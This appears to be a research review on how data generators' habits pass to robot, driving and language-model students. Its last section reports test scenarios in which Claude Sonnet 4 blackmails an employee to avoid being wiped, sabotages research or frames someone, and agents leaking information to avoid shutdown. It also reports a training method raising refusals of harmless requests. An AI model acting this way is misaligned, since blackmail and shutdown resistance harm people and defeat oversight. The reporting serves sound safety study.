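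Training does not always average out the roughness in a planner's paths. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026) notes that most neural motion planners, networks that do a planner's job, learn from sampling-based paths because these take little computation to generate, even though the paths are not smooth. In its experiment with a seven-joint arm, ordinary training on a mixture of rough and high-quality paths produced substantially rougher motion than a method designed to learn from suboptimal data. Diffusion policies don't average the recorded actions, which may be why the roughness remained here but mostly disappeared in Fishman and colleagues' network.

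More planner data seems to do little to reduce collisions once the network has learned from the existing data. *NeurRAFT* (2026) continued training a converged network on the same imitation objective, and its results changed by 0.02 percentage points on average. Tuning it towards paths with more clearance improved every measure. *ELMP* (2026) found that a policy cloned from 600,000 planned paths collided in 31.9% of tests, whereas one cloned from 10,000 and then trained directly to minimize a cost function collided in 19.4%. Adding a penalty for the gripper's path length to that function made the paths much shorter and reduced clearance slightly. The balance between length and clearance can therefore change without new demonstrations, which suggests that the planner's data had set that balance during imitation.

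### One person's recordings, a thousand times over

Many robot datasets start from a few human recordings and multiply them by program. Mandlekar, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *MimicGen*, had one operator record about ten demonstrations for each task by remote control. Each segment of a recording covers one object that the robot handles. For a new scene, the software picks a recorded segment for the first object and shifts the hand's path to match:

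$$T'_{\rm hand}=T'_{\rm object}\,T_{\rm object}^{-1}\,T_{\rm hand}$$

Each $T$ is a matrix that gives a position and orientation. Unprimed matrices describe the recording, and primed ones describe the new scene. The product $T_{\rm object}^{-1}T_{\rm hand}$ is the hand's pose relative to the object, and the formula keeps it unchanged. If the operator's hand came down on a mug from 10 cm above and a little to the left of the handle, the new path approaches the mug in the same way wherever the mug now stands.

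The software then adds a straight line from the robot's current position to the start of the shifted segment. The robot follows the line and then the segment, opening and closing the gripper as in the recording, and moves on to the next object. The 50,000 demonstrations are the successful runs across 18 tasks.

The method assumes that each stage of a task concerns one object, that someone has specified the order of the stages, and that the object's position is known when each stage begins. The training data for a coffee-making robot therefore contains only one order of operations, even if another would work as well. The straight connecting lines don't account for obstacles. The final check removes any line that hits something and spoils the task, but keeps one that brushes past a cup if the task still succeeds.

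That check can also change whose habits dominate the dataset. In a gear-assembly task with ten source recordings, more than 850 of the 1,000 kept demonstrations came from three of them, although the software had tried all ten about equally often. Only 8.2% of attempts succeeded overall. The filtering formula from the previous section implies that attempts based on those three recordings succeeded about 23% of the time, and attempts based on the other seven less than 2%. In a needle-threading task, one recording supplied over 170 demonstrations and another fewer than ten.

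The three dominant recordings may be better, or their approach angle may happen to suit the new layouts. Either way, the generator also copies everything else about them many times over, including any pause or odd wrist angle that had no bearing on success. Mandlekar and colleagues list this bias among the method's limitations.

A demonstration can also succeed at its task while handling objects roughly. *DiscoDemo* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) to train a program that generates demonstrations, then checked the successful runs for unwanted contact and excessive force. In a task that required inserting a peg into a board, only 24% of the successful runs passed. Demonstrations selected only for success shoved the board about 10 cm, while filtering for contact and force reduced this to about 2 cm. A dataset that kept every successful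 run would have presented the shoving as part of the task. *DiscoDemo* measured the shoving only in the demonstrations, not in the robot trained on them.

### Detours, speed and grip

Park and colleagues also compared generators, and their comparison is the best evidence so far of a robot arm copying a manner of movement. They fine-tuned separate copies of one large pretrained model, which turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements, each on 3,000 successful demonstrations from a different generator. The generators included a scripted motion planner, MimicGen and several programs trained by reinforcement learning. All the datasets passed through the same safety filter.

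Policies trained on MimicGen data often took much longer to finish, even when they succeeded. When putting a banana in a bowl, the robot could take an unnecessary detour around the banana before picking it up. Park and colleagues suggest that it inherited the detour from the human recordings that MimicGen had multiplied. Policies trained on data from one of the reinforcement-learning programs, which tended to find a single direct route, finished fastest.

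The detour is good evidence of an inherited assumption, not just lost skill. The robot still got the banana into the bowl, and the same network with the same training recipe took shorter routes when its data did. However, the team averaged completion times over successful runs only, so a policy that succeeds mainly on easy layouts looks faster than it is. The test layouts also came from the same range as the training layouts, and nobody has shown that the detour would persist in an unfamiliar kitchen.

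Speed can be inherited just as indirectly. Park and colleagues limited how fast the reinforcement-learning program and the scripted planner could move each joint. They took the limits from the human recordings, using the speed that the operators' joint movements stayed below 95% of the time. An operator who was cautious with the virtual-reality controller would therefore have slowed down even the generators that never replay a human movement. Designers can also choose speeds directly. *TacMind* (2026), which synthesises demonstrations for robots with touch sensors, keeps the arm steady in free space and slows it down near contact.

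The method in *One-Shot Real-World Demonstration Synthesis for Scalable Bimanual Manipulation* (Zhou and Jia, 2025) copies a person's grip by design. It generates thousands of two-armed demonstrations from one recording. It transfers the original grasp to each new object with the formula MimicGen uses for the hand's path, and adjusts the grasp for the object's size. If the person in the recording held a bottle by its neck, the robot holds it near the neck in every generated demonstration. A robot trained on this data would have no example of holding the bottle around the middle, which might be safer when it is full.

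*TacMind* also uses the same strategy in every demonstration of a task, on the grounds that large variations make the right action ambiguous. Zhu and colleagues' cylinder results support this, but Park and colleagues' results do not. They rewarded their best generator for finding several ways to succeed. Policies trained on its data succeeded 62% of the time in simulation and 78% on a real arm, compared with 40% and 39% for the strongest alternative. Policies trained on a single direct route did badly once a small error took them off it.

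The two findings may be compatible. An RRT draws new random targets throughout a path, so its demonstrations change direction for no visible reason. Park and colleagues' generator picks one style at the start of each run and keeps to it. Their gains also peaked at a moderate reward for variety and fell when the reward was stronger. A dataset with several strategies leaves the robot more than one way to do the task, instead of permanently fixing one arbitrary choice.

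### When generated data do as well as human data

Robots trained on generated data can succeed about as often as robots trained on the same amount of human data, despite the bad habits that generators pass on. Mandlekar and colleagues compared 200 human demonstrations with 200 that MimicGen had generated from only ten human recordings, and found similar success rates in most cases. Training on 1,000 generated demonstrations instead of the original ten recordings raised success from 19% to 98% at threading a needle, and from 1% to 82% at a three-piece assembly.

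The number and quality of the recordings also mattered less than one would expect from the gear-assembly figures. Using 50 or 200 source recordings instead of ten changed success rates by 2 to 21 percentage points, and recordings by inexperienced operators gave comparable results.

This is strong evidence that multiplying demonstrations works, but it reveals little about inheritance, because a success rate does not measure how a robot succeeds. A policy that circles the banana gets the same score as one that goes straight to it. The comparison would have to include path length, clearance or grip to detect the difference.

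The results on real robots were weaker. Policies trained on MimicGen data stacked blocks in 36% of trials and completed a coffee-machine task in 14%, although policies trained on the original recordings alone never succeeded. Mandlekar and colleagues suspect that the straight connecting lines hurt performance, because they had stretched these from 5 steps to 50 to protect the hardware. The robot can't easily judge from the camera image where it is along such a line, so the movement is hard to imitate. A safety precaution in the generator may have made the robot less capable without giving it any preference.

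*DemoGen* (Xue, Deng and colleagues, 2025) generates demonstrations without running the robot. The software shifts the parts of one recording where the hand works on an object, plans new movements through the free space between those parts, and edits the recorded 3D points to show the objects in their new places. Each demonstration takes a hundredth of a second to make, compared with the paper's estimate of about two minutes for MimicGen on a real robot. The robot learns to handle the object by copying a person, and to approach it by copying a planner's path or, on an uncluttered table, a straight line. Because the movements are never run during generation, no success check can skew the data, but the method depends on the edited movements being right.

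Across eight real tasks, average success rose from 11.0% to 74.6%, but each generated demonstration was less useful than a fresh one. In simulation, 100 to 200 demonstrations generated from a single recording gave 88% success on average, compared with 91% from 25 separately produced demonstrations. Xue and colleagues attribute this to the single camera. An edited scene always shows the side of the object that faced the camera in the original recording, so the image becomes less realistic the further the object moves.

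Planner-made data are now also used to pretrain general-purpose robot models. Park and colleagues count InternData-A1, a synthetic dataset for this purpose, and the data generator RoboTwin 2.0 among the pipelines that use motion planning to connect the important poses of a task. A planner's preference in such a dataset could reach every robot that uses a fine-tuned version of the model. It is unclear how much of that preference would remain after fine-tuning on other data, and we can't find out by comparing success rates.

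A policy can also depart from its source, as it did in one of Xue and colleagues' tasks. A robot hand had to roll up a flattened piece of plasticine, and all its training data came from a single recording, so every demonstration had the same number of rolling motions. The trained robot made two to five, depending on how the plasticine behaved.

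## What do driving models inherit from experts that see more than they do?

Studies of robot arms rarely separate how well a demonstrator performs a task from the way it performs it. Driving researchers have come closer by changing how an expert drives while its own score stayed about the same.

Researchers who study this question mostly work in the CARLA driving simulator, using a two-stage method called learning by cheating. They first build a privileged expert, which reads the state of the traffic directly from the simulator. While the expert drives, the simulator records what the car's cameras and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) would have picked up. A second model, the student, then learns to predict the expert's path and speed from those recordings.

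*What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) names two popular sources of such data in CARLA: Think2Drive, an expert trained by reinforcement learning, and PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that Jens Beißwenger published in 2024. Because PDM-Lite's rules are public, researchers can often trace a student's habit to a particular rule.

### How PDM-Lite drives

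*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) describes how PDM-Lite uses a search algorithm to join a sparse list of map coordinates into a detailed path along the lanes. To get around an obstacle, it shifts part of the path into the next lane. It predicts how every moving road user will move over the next two seconds, assuming that each keeps steering and accelerating as it does now. It then picks a road user to follow and calculates a target speed with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for car-following.

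Next, PDM-Lite simulates its own car at that speed and checks whether the car's outline would overlap another road user's. If so, it sets the target speed to zero. A controller steers towards a point further along the path, and a fitted formula converts the target speed into throttle and brake.

These rules leave some behaviour out of the data. Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) point out in *RoG-DAgger* that PDM-Lite responds to a predicted collision mainly by braking along its planned path, without checking that braking will prevent the collision. A student therefore gets few examples of swerving. The overlap check is also all-or-nothing, so passing a van with 10 cm to spare counts the same as passing it with a metre.

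PDM-Lite still drives well by CARLA's main measure, the driving score. The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for a vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. PDM-Lite scores 97.0 on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes of about 150 metres with one hazard each, and the student that Zimmerlin and colleagues trained on its driving scored 84.2.

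Scores fall quickly on longer routes because the penalties multiply. If a car hits another vehicle at random once every 2 km on average and does nothing else wrong, its expected score is about 97 on a 150-metre route but 67 on a 2 km one. On very long routes, a car can even score higher by stopping early. Zimmerlin and colleagues raised their student's score from 0.96 to 5.10 on routes averaging 12 km by making it stop after about 1 km.

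### Braking for someone the camera can't see

By default, the expert PDM-Lite slows down early for a pedestrian who is about to enter its path, even if a parked vehicle still hides the pedestrian from the camera. Zimmerlin and colleagues adjusted its car-following formula so that it braked later and harder, when the pedestrian was easier to see, and stopped about four metres away. Student models trained on the adjusted expert hit pedestrians about a quarter as often, although the expert's own rate of pedestrian collisions didn't change.

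The team's explanation is that in the new data, a visible person directly in front of the car gives a clear signal to brake. With the old data, the student had to infer from the scene where a pedestrian might appear, and could at best average the expert's responses to scenes that looked the same. The expert's early braking probably also removed useful examples. It had already slowed down by the time a pedestrian came into view, so few recordings would have shown a fast-moving car with a person just ahead.

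A failure at night fits this account. A student turned into a street where a pedestrian was barely visible until the headlights reached them, a few frames before the collision. The expert doesn't need headlights and would have braked earlier. Zimmerlin and colleagues think the student was by then in a situation outside its training data, where it had never learned to brake. The expert that braked earlier produced the more dangerous student, though the fourfold figure is approximate and the explanation for the night-time failure comes from inspecting it, not from a separate experiment.

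### Limiting what the expert reacts to

A year later, Nguyen and colleagues changed more of PDM-Lite's rules and called the result LEAD. They wanted to reduce three mismatches between expert and student. The expert knows about road users the student can't see (visibility), has exact speed readings (uncertainty), and has a detailed route, while the student receives only an occasional map coordinate (intent).

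To reduce the visibility mismatch, LEAD ignores road users outside the student's camera view, adjusting for weather and time of day. It stops only for traffic lights that the camera can capture. The student isn't told the speed limit, so LEAD keeps to the typical speed of nearby traffic when that is below the limit.

To account for uncertainty, LEAD brakes for visible hazards nearby even when it predicts no collision, and it slows down at night and in heavy rain. When it turns across oncoming traffic, it treats the other vehicles as larger than they are.

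The team trained the same network on data from each expert, keeping the amount of data and the places it came from the same. Switching from PDM-Lite's data to LEAD's raised the student's average driving score over three training runs from 22.5 to 34.1 on Longest6 v2, a set of 36 routes of about 2 km each, and from 83.6 to 84.9 on Bench2Drive. The experts' own scores were almost identical. Both scored 73 on Longest6 v2, and on Bench2Drive PDM-Lite scored 97.0 and LEAD 96.8. This is good evidence that an expert's style affects the student separately from its skill. But the team changed several rules together, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them helped.

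Zimmerlin and colleagues improved their student by making the expert brake later, whereas many of LEAD's changes made the expert more cautious. Both sets of changes made the expert's actions depend more on things the student can detect, such as a person in the road, darkness or rain. Extra caution seems to help if the student can perceive the reason for it. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) accordingly treats how well an expert drives and how easily a student can learn from it as separate properties.

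### Careful rules and careless students

A student can learn bad driving habits from PDM-Lite even when its view isn't limited by a camera. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) trained a student that receives the exact positions of surrounding objects. They then moved objects, or the car itself, and recorded how the student's plan changed.

The student sometimes clipped obstacles as it passed them, usually because it returned to its lane too early. The expert, PDM-Lite, uses the same controller and doesn't have this problem, so the error was in the student's planned path. PDM-Lite passes so close to obstacles that a small error in copying its path can cause a collision.

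The student had also memorised the shape of the expert's lane changes. PDM-Lite starts each change at a consistent distance from the obstacle, so the data contain little variation. When the team placed the car closer, the student planned almost the same gentle curve and drove into the obstacle.

The student's most striking shortcut appeared when it had to pass an obstacle using the oncoming lane. PDM-Lite pulls out only when the road is clear, and the dataset contains only successful drives, so a car in the recordings that has already turned towards the other lane can safely keep going. The team rotated the student's car in four scenarios where oncoming traffic should have made it wait. At around 10 to 15 degrees, its planned speed jumped to normal driving speed.

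Rotating the car, like remounting the robot arm with its home position on the other side, separates two things that always occurred together in the data. Here they were a clear road and a turned car, and the student's behaviour followed the car's angle. The expert had checked for traffic every time, but the student learned to ignore traffic once the car had started to turn. Training on slightly shifted and rotated positions reduced the problem but did not remove it.

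*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a later paper from the same team, tested several students on pairs of routes that differ in one respect, such as the type of obstacle. PlanT 2.0's success rate fell from 85% on familiar scenarios to 58% on the altered ones. The expert, PDM-Lite, dropped only from 97% to 95%, although the team had extended it to handle the new scenarios. When trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road, PlanT 2.0 often failed to stop, even with their exact positions as input. The expert's overlap check doesn't depend on the type of obstacle, but the student apparently failed to infer that rule from the few types in its data.

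Imperfect copying can also make a student more careful than its expert. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) describes a student trained on an older expert that chose among four speeds (29, 18, 7 and 0 km/h). The student averaged over what the expert might do next, so it predicted speeds across the whole range and slowed down at green lights that could turn red. A second version, which estimated the probability of each speed, hit vehicles 1.25 times per kilometre when it drove at the most likely speed and 0.83 times when it drove at the probability-weighted average. Averaging made the robot arm hit the shelf, but here it produced a useful caution that the expert had never shown.

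### Steering at the target point

Jaeger and colleagues also identified a shortcut shared by several of the best CARLA students at the time. CARLA researchers usually show a student where to go by giving it a *target point*, a map coordinate in the centre of the lane ahead. In the 2023 tests, these points averaged about 30 metres apart. The expert's path always passes through them, so "follow the lane" and "head for the next point" usually fit the recordings equally well.

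To separate the two, the team forced the car out of its lane. The students steered towards the nearest target point, which brought the car back to the centre of its lane if the point was close. If the point lay beyond a bend, the car cut the corner and drove into the opposing lane.

The shortcut made students much better at finishing routes. A student that received target points completed 84% of the distance on average and never strayed far from its route. An otherwise similar student that received commands such as "turn right" completed 56% and left its route 0.86 times per kilometre. The recordings show an expert that stays in its lane, so students can't learn from them how to recover after drifting out, and the target points made up for that.

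Jaeger and colleagues blamed the shortcut on the network's design. Some students averaged their representation of the scene into a single summary, which lost much of the information about where things were, so they relied on the target point's precise coordinates instead. Replacing the averaging with a transformer decoder, which keeps track of positions, reduced collisions with fixed objects from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding training images from shifted and rotated cameras reduced them further, to 0.10.

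Nguyen and colleagues found that the shortcut persisted even in a student with this better design, and proposed a different explanation. A single target point doesn't specify a manoeuvre with several steps, such as a lane change, so the student heads straight for the point instead. The network also received the point very late, in a small component that had little capacity for information about the scene. Their student would steer aggressively towards a point in the next lane and ignore traffic in the way.

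That small component affected steering but not speed. This caused no trouble in training, because the expert was always on its route and its steering and speed matched. When the student drifted off the route, it turned sharply towards the target point at a speed that didn't suit the turn.

The team removed the component and fed in the target point alongside the scene information. They then gave the student three target points (the previous, current and next) instead of one. The table shows the driving score after each change, with the expert's score for comparison.

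| Student or expert | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Student trained on PDM-Lite's driving | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Same student trained on LEAD's driving | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Target point fed in earlier | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three target points | 42.1 | 89.3 |
| More data, more sensors and a larger network | 62 | 95.2 |
| LEAD expert | 73 | 96.8 |

On Bench2Drive, the final student scores within two points of its expert. The gap is wider in the share of routes completed without an infraction, which is 86.8% for the student and 96.6% for the expert.

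The two explanations are compatible. The expert's data make the shortcut possible, because the path always runs through the target points, and the network's design affects how strongly the student relies on it. Weakening the shortcut made the student stray from its route more often, because it no longer steered back to a target point after drifting and behaviour cloning had not taught it another way to recover.

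Students can also depend on how target points were chosen during data collection. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) examined two older models, UniAD and VAD, which received target points on a different schedule in Bench2Drive evaluation than in their training data. Matching the schedules raised UniAD's driving score from 19.8 to 26.1 and VAD's from 52.5 to 59.3.

### What to demonstrate at a parked van

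An expert restricted so that it can't detect hidden pedestrians has no reason to slow down for parked vans, as a careful driver would, unless its designer writes a rule for blind spots.

*Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tested a published student from the LEAD project on 100 new routes with roadworks, jaywalkers and hidden road users. The student scored 40.0, compared with 94.7 on Bench2Drive. It collided on nine of the 15 routes with hidden road users, while SimLingo, a camera-only student that learned from PDM-Lite, collided on six. The result gives no sign that LEAD's student had learned to anticipate hidden people, but a difference of three routes between models with different sensors and networks doesn't show that LEAD's data are worse.

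On one stormy night-time route, both student models hit a child who ran into the road, LEAD's at 21 km/h and SimLingo at 36 km/h. LEAD's expert slows down in the dark, so its student may have inherited the lower speed, but one run isn't enough to show that.

Other results from 2026 suggest that restricting the expert's view brings only a small gain on short routes. Zhong and colleagues limited PDM-Lite to road users within the student's field of view, then used it to correct SimLingo in situations that SimLingo's own driving had led to. They also gave the expert more ways to avoid a collision and changed when it took over. The modified expert scored 93.4 on Bench2Drive, below the original's 97.0, yet SimLingo's score rose from 85.1 to 90.1.

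Most of that improvement seems to come from the other changes. Removing the limit on the expert's view lowered the student's driving score by 0.6 points and its success rate by 2.9 percentage points, in a comparison with one trained model per version. Using the new expert in a rival training method produced no gain (86.8 against 87.6).

Correcting a student in the situations its own driving leads to can raise its overall score while also causing more at-fault collisions. In *OPTED*, Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026) did this with a privileged expert trained by reinforcement learning, in simulations rebuilt from real driving recordings. The overall score of a camera-only student from the LEAD project rose from 26.5% to 41.8%, but its rate of at-fault collisions rose from 10.2% to 23.4%. The expert's extra information isn't necessarily the cause, since training the same student on the recorded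 human driving raised the collision rate to 26.0%.

A more direct solution is to build caution about blind spots into the expert. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does this with pairs of scenarios, one with a pedestrian hidden behind an obstruction and a control without the pedestrian. The expert slows down before the obstruction in both, and brakes to a stop only after the pedestrian emerges and a reaction delay passes. Before the pedestrian emerges, the student sees the same approach and the same action in both scenarios, so it has a consistent example of caution to copy.

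Another option is to train without an expert. In *Pictura*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy called Alberti entirely by reinforcement learning from simple rendered camera views. Alberti slows down where its view ends and speeds up again once the road ahead is clear. No expert demonstrated this behavior, but the designers' choices still matter, because how much Alberti slows down presumably depends on the collision penalty and on how often someone emerges from behind an obstruction in the simulator.

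It is unclear how far an expert's style would carry over to driving on real roads. When Nguyen and colleagues added CARLA data to the training of models for real-world benchmarks, they used only the labels that describe the scene and left out LEAD's driving, because its style didn't match the human drivers'.

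## What does the model that writes the examples add to a constitution?

PDM-Lite's braking rule is a few lines of code, so a researcher who suspects a problem with it can read the code. A constitution is readable too, but a model has to decide what it requires in each conversation before it can be used to generate training data. Anthropic describes *Claude's Constitution* (2026) as the final authority on its vision for its Claude models and says that all other training should be consistent with it. The training examples still depend on how the model that writes them interprets the constitution.

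### From sixteen principles to an assistant

The method dates from December 2022, when Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Constitutional AI* how they trained an assistant to be harmless without asking people to label harmful answers. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which complied with most requests, and wrote 16 principles about harm.

In the first stage, the helpful model answered a prompt meant to elicit a harmful response. The team then asked it to criticise its answer under a randomly chosen principle and revise the answer accordingly. The model did this four times per prompt, with a new randomly chosen principle each time. There were about 183,000 prompts, more than three quarters of them written by a model. The team fine-tuned a new model on the revisions from every round, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

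In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another model picked the better one according to one principle, again chosen at random. The team trained a preference model on these choices and on human labels for helpfulness, then used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. Any bias in the judging model's choices therefore went into the reward. Crowdworkers judged the final assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels, and it was rarely evasive.

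The only human input on harm was the principles and a few worked examples. Bai and colleagues describe the preference model as containing "LM [language model] interpretations of a set of principles".

### What one sentence leaves open

One prompt in the paper is a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the helpful model suggested an app. The principle was an instruction to look for anything "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal" in the answer and then remove it. The revised answer says that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy, strongly advises against it and warns of legal trouble.

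Many other answers would have satisfied the same principle, such as a bare refusal or a suggestion to ask the neighbour for the password or use a library's wifi. The model's answer cited privacy as the harm, added a legal warning, and offered no other way to get online. In another example, where the user asks how to steal from a grocery store, the model did address the likely need by suggesting food banks. A student trained on thousands of such answers will learn some pattern for when to address the need behind a request, although the wifi principle doesn't mention this.

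The grocery answer was critiqued and revised four times. The second critique described it as perfect. The fourth was that frank talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, though nothing in the prompt suggested a child, and the final revision dropped the statement that theft is illegal. Bai and colleagues found that critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but that the revisions were still generally less harmful. Because they trained on the revisions from every round, the one written with children in mind would count as much as any other.

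Models also differ in how they fill such gaps. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from an earlier constitution for Claude and asked five open models whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

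These figures overstate how far apart the models are. If each of five models independently departed from a common reading 13% of the time, they would split on half the conversations, since 1 − 0.87⁵ is about 0.5. To split on 85%, each would have to depart about a third of the time, which is a serious disagreement. All five models leaned towards broad readings, but by different amounts. For instance, a rule to minimise harm could be read narrowly to cover only physical injury, or broadly to include hurt feelings and damaged reputations.

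He and colleagues infer that changing the model in a constitutional pipeline could change the resulting assistant, even if the rules stay the same. However, they compared judgments, not assistants trained on them. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) provides some supporting evidence from finished models. It tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 conflicts between values and found systematic differences between model families, even where their training objectives were similar.

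*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026), which recovers principles from preference data, reports that votes agreed 73% of the time across models and 81% within one model. By that measure, most of the disagreement remains even if a developer never changes the model, since it falls only from 27% to 19%.

### Why ten thousand correct choices were not enough

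Kutasov and colleagues measured how much the wording around a choice affects a student model. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three scenarios that tempt an AI agent to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In the blackmail scenario, the agent reads a company's email and learns that an employee called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the agent. Sonnet 4 took the harmful action 22% of the time, averaged over the three scenarios.

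Training the model on about 10,000 transcripts only reduced the rate to 15%, even though every transcript had passed the AI judge's filter and showed the right response to a temptation much like those in the test.

The team then had the model write its answers under a short statement of values, filtered the answers in the same way, and deleted the statement before training. With the best statement, the rate fell to about 3%. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, because they got similar results after cutting some of the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each.

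The assistant resists temptation in both datasets, but for different reasons. In a sample written without the statement, an assistant that inspects fishing boats considers sabotaging a rival system. It mostly weighs which system is safer and how it can meet its own goals, and adds briefly that sabotage would compromise its integrity. In a sample written with the statement, the assistant reasons from its obligations. It says that it opposes deception, that altering the data would falsify records, and that it should object to an unfair performance measure openly and through proper channels. The student learned from this reasoning as well as from the choices, although the filter checked only the choices.

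The best statement prescribed specific values, describing an assistant that opposes deception, follows established rules, argues openly against rules it finds unjust, and ends up "defaulting to humans to make the final decision". The team also tried statements about single values, such as honesty, deference or transparency. The combined version ranked first because it did best on tests for blackmail, sabotage and framing, but those tests provide little evidence on how an assistant should treat an unjust rule.

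### The rewriting step

A much smaller dataset of advice on ethical dilemmas worked at least as well. In each dilemma, the user, not the AI, could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. A model invented the dilemma from a section of the constitution, and Claude drafted the user's prompt and then rewrote it to be more realistic. Claude answered under extra instructions to follow the constitution, and a fresh copy of Claude did the final rewrite with the relevant section in its context.

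The team then repeated the training with single steps left out. The table shows how often the resulting models took the harmful action.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Correct refusals, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals written under the best value statement, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same method with 85 million tokens | about 1% |
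| Advice on dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, without rewriting the prompts | 2% |
| Advice, without rewriting the answers | 19% |

Leaving out the prompt rewrite made no clear difference, since 2% is within the error bars. Leaving out the answer rewrite removed nearly all of the benefit, even though the draft answers already came from a model told to follow the constitution. The answer rewrite's benefit could have come from the text of the constitution, the chance to revise, or fuller reasoning. Testing a rewrite without the constitution in view would help to separate these explanations.

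The team had Sonnet 4 write the examples because Opus 4, the larger model, was more prone to the fault they were trying to correct. Sonnet 4 was also the model being trained, so the improvement can't have come from imitating a better model. It misbehaved in 22% of tests before training on the examples it wrote, and in about 1% afterward. The team chose the writer partly for how it already behaved, so the choice was a judgment about values.

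In one rewritten transcript that the team published, chosen at random, a security architect for a power grid explains that any automatic defence affecting more than 10% of the network needs human approval, and that attackers now move faster than the people who approve it. The architect asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to recommend a number, says the decision belongs to the operators, executives and perhaps regulators, and proposes a tiered scheme in which people still approve anything that could seriously disrupt service.

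This is sensible advice, but a consultant who cared just as much about human oversight might have said "15%, if you fix the cause of the last outage first". If the same reluctance appears throughout the dataset, a student model could also show it when asked how much to save for retirement, which has nothing to do with oversight. One transcript can't show how common the habit is, and a blackmail test would not detect it.

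The team corrected habits that were easy to spot. It instructed the writing model to avoid the names Chen and Sarah, and noted that real users rarely open with "Hi there" or write long, well-organised messages. If the model's advice consistently leaned one way, that would be harder to notice, because each answer can look reasonable on its own.

### Documents, stories and a healthy mind

Kutasov and colleagues think that their model misbehaved in situations its safety training didn't cover, where it relied on what it had learned about how AIs behave from ordinary text, including science fiction. In one test, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

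They therefore tried *synthetic document fine-tuning*, training on model-written texts that resemble ordinary documents rather than conversations. Claude came up with about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divided them into several thousand subtypes. It then drafted, rewrote and scored the documents. Some discussed the constitution, and others were stories about AIs that behave well.

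A large set of these documents that emphasized the stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The 65% is not comparable with the earlier 22%, because it covers only the blackmail scenarios and comes from models that had little other safety training. The stories were not about blackmail, so the models did not improve by copying a correct answer to the test.

About 12,000 of the stories were meant to show good mental health. Their AI characters set boundaries, manage self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations, and the narration describes how they ought to experience the situation. Adding these stories reduced harmful behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The team reasoned that a language model's knowledge of characters comes largely from human psychology, so a mentally healthy character might carry its good behaviour into new situations as a healthy person would.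 The team also says any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have worked as well.

Modelling an AI on a healthy human mind is a choice about the AI's character as well as a training technique. Someone could want an assistant to be honest and careful without wanting it to set boundaries with its users. The tests measured how often the model did harm, not whether people would welcome its other traits.

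### Separating the text from its writer

To find out what a generator contributes, researchers usually use a *matched control*, a model trained in the same way on data from a generator that lacks the trait under study. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) built one in *Constitutional adapters*. They had Claude Opus 5 write roughly 18,000 documents based on Claude's constitution and a similar number based on a handbook about careful work, which contained no ethical content. The two pipelines were otherwise almost identical. They trained small add-on modules on each set and attached them to models of at most 8 billion parameters from four families.

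In the main test model, the constitution modules almost eliminated one type of misbehaviour, in which an agent leaks embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid a shutdown. Effects in the other three families were generally similar but smaller and less consistent. The handbook modules made the main model easier to talk into harmful answers. Polished examples from a well-behaved writer were therefore not enough to make a model safer; the content of the document also mattered.

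Lowet and Kurzeja also subtracted the handbook module from the constitution module to cancel what the two sets had in common, such as tone and format. The combined module resisted persistent attackers better than the constitution module alone, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points. Subtraction can't remove Opus 5's interpretation of the constitution, because that appears in only one of the two sets. Isolating it would require having a different model write examples from the same constitution and training the same student on them.

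*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) used the same writer, GLM 4.5 Air, to train different student models. The researchers wrote a constitution of about ten first-person sentences for each of 11 personas, including loving, sarcastic and deliberately harmful ones. GLM read each constitution and answered a set of prompts in character. Each student answered the same prompts without the constitution and was then trained to prefer GLM's answers to its own.

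For each persona, the students then wrote 10,000 reflections on their character and 2,000 conversations with themselves to use as training data. These texts added details beyond the constitution, as Maiya and colleagues intended. A Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and gave itself eight guiding principles. This material made the personas more stable. After a first reply in the ordinary assistant's voice, the Llama models were more likely to return to character, and a classifier's score for recognising the right persona rose from 0.79 to 0.95.

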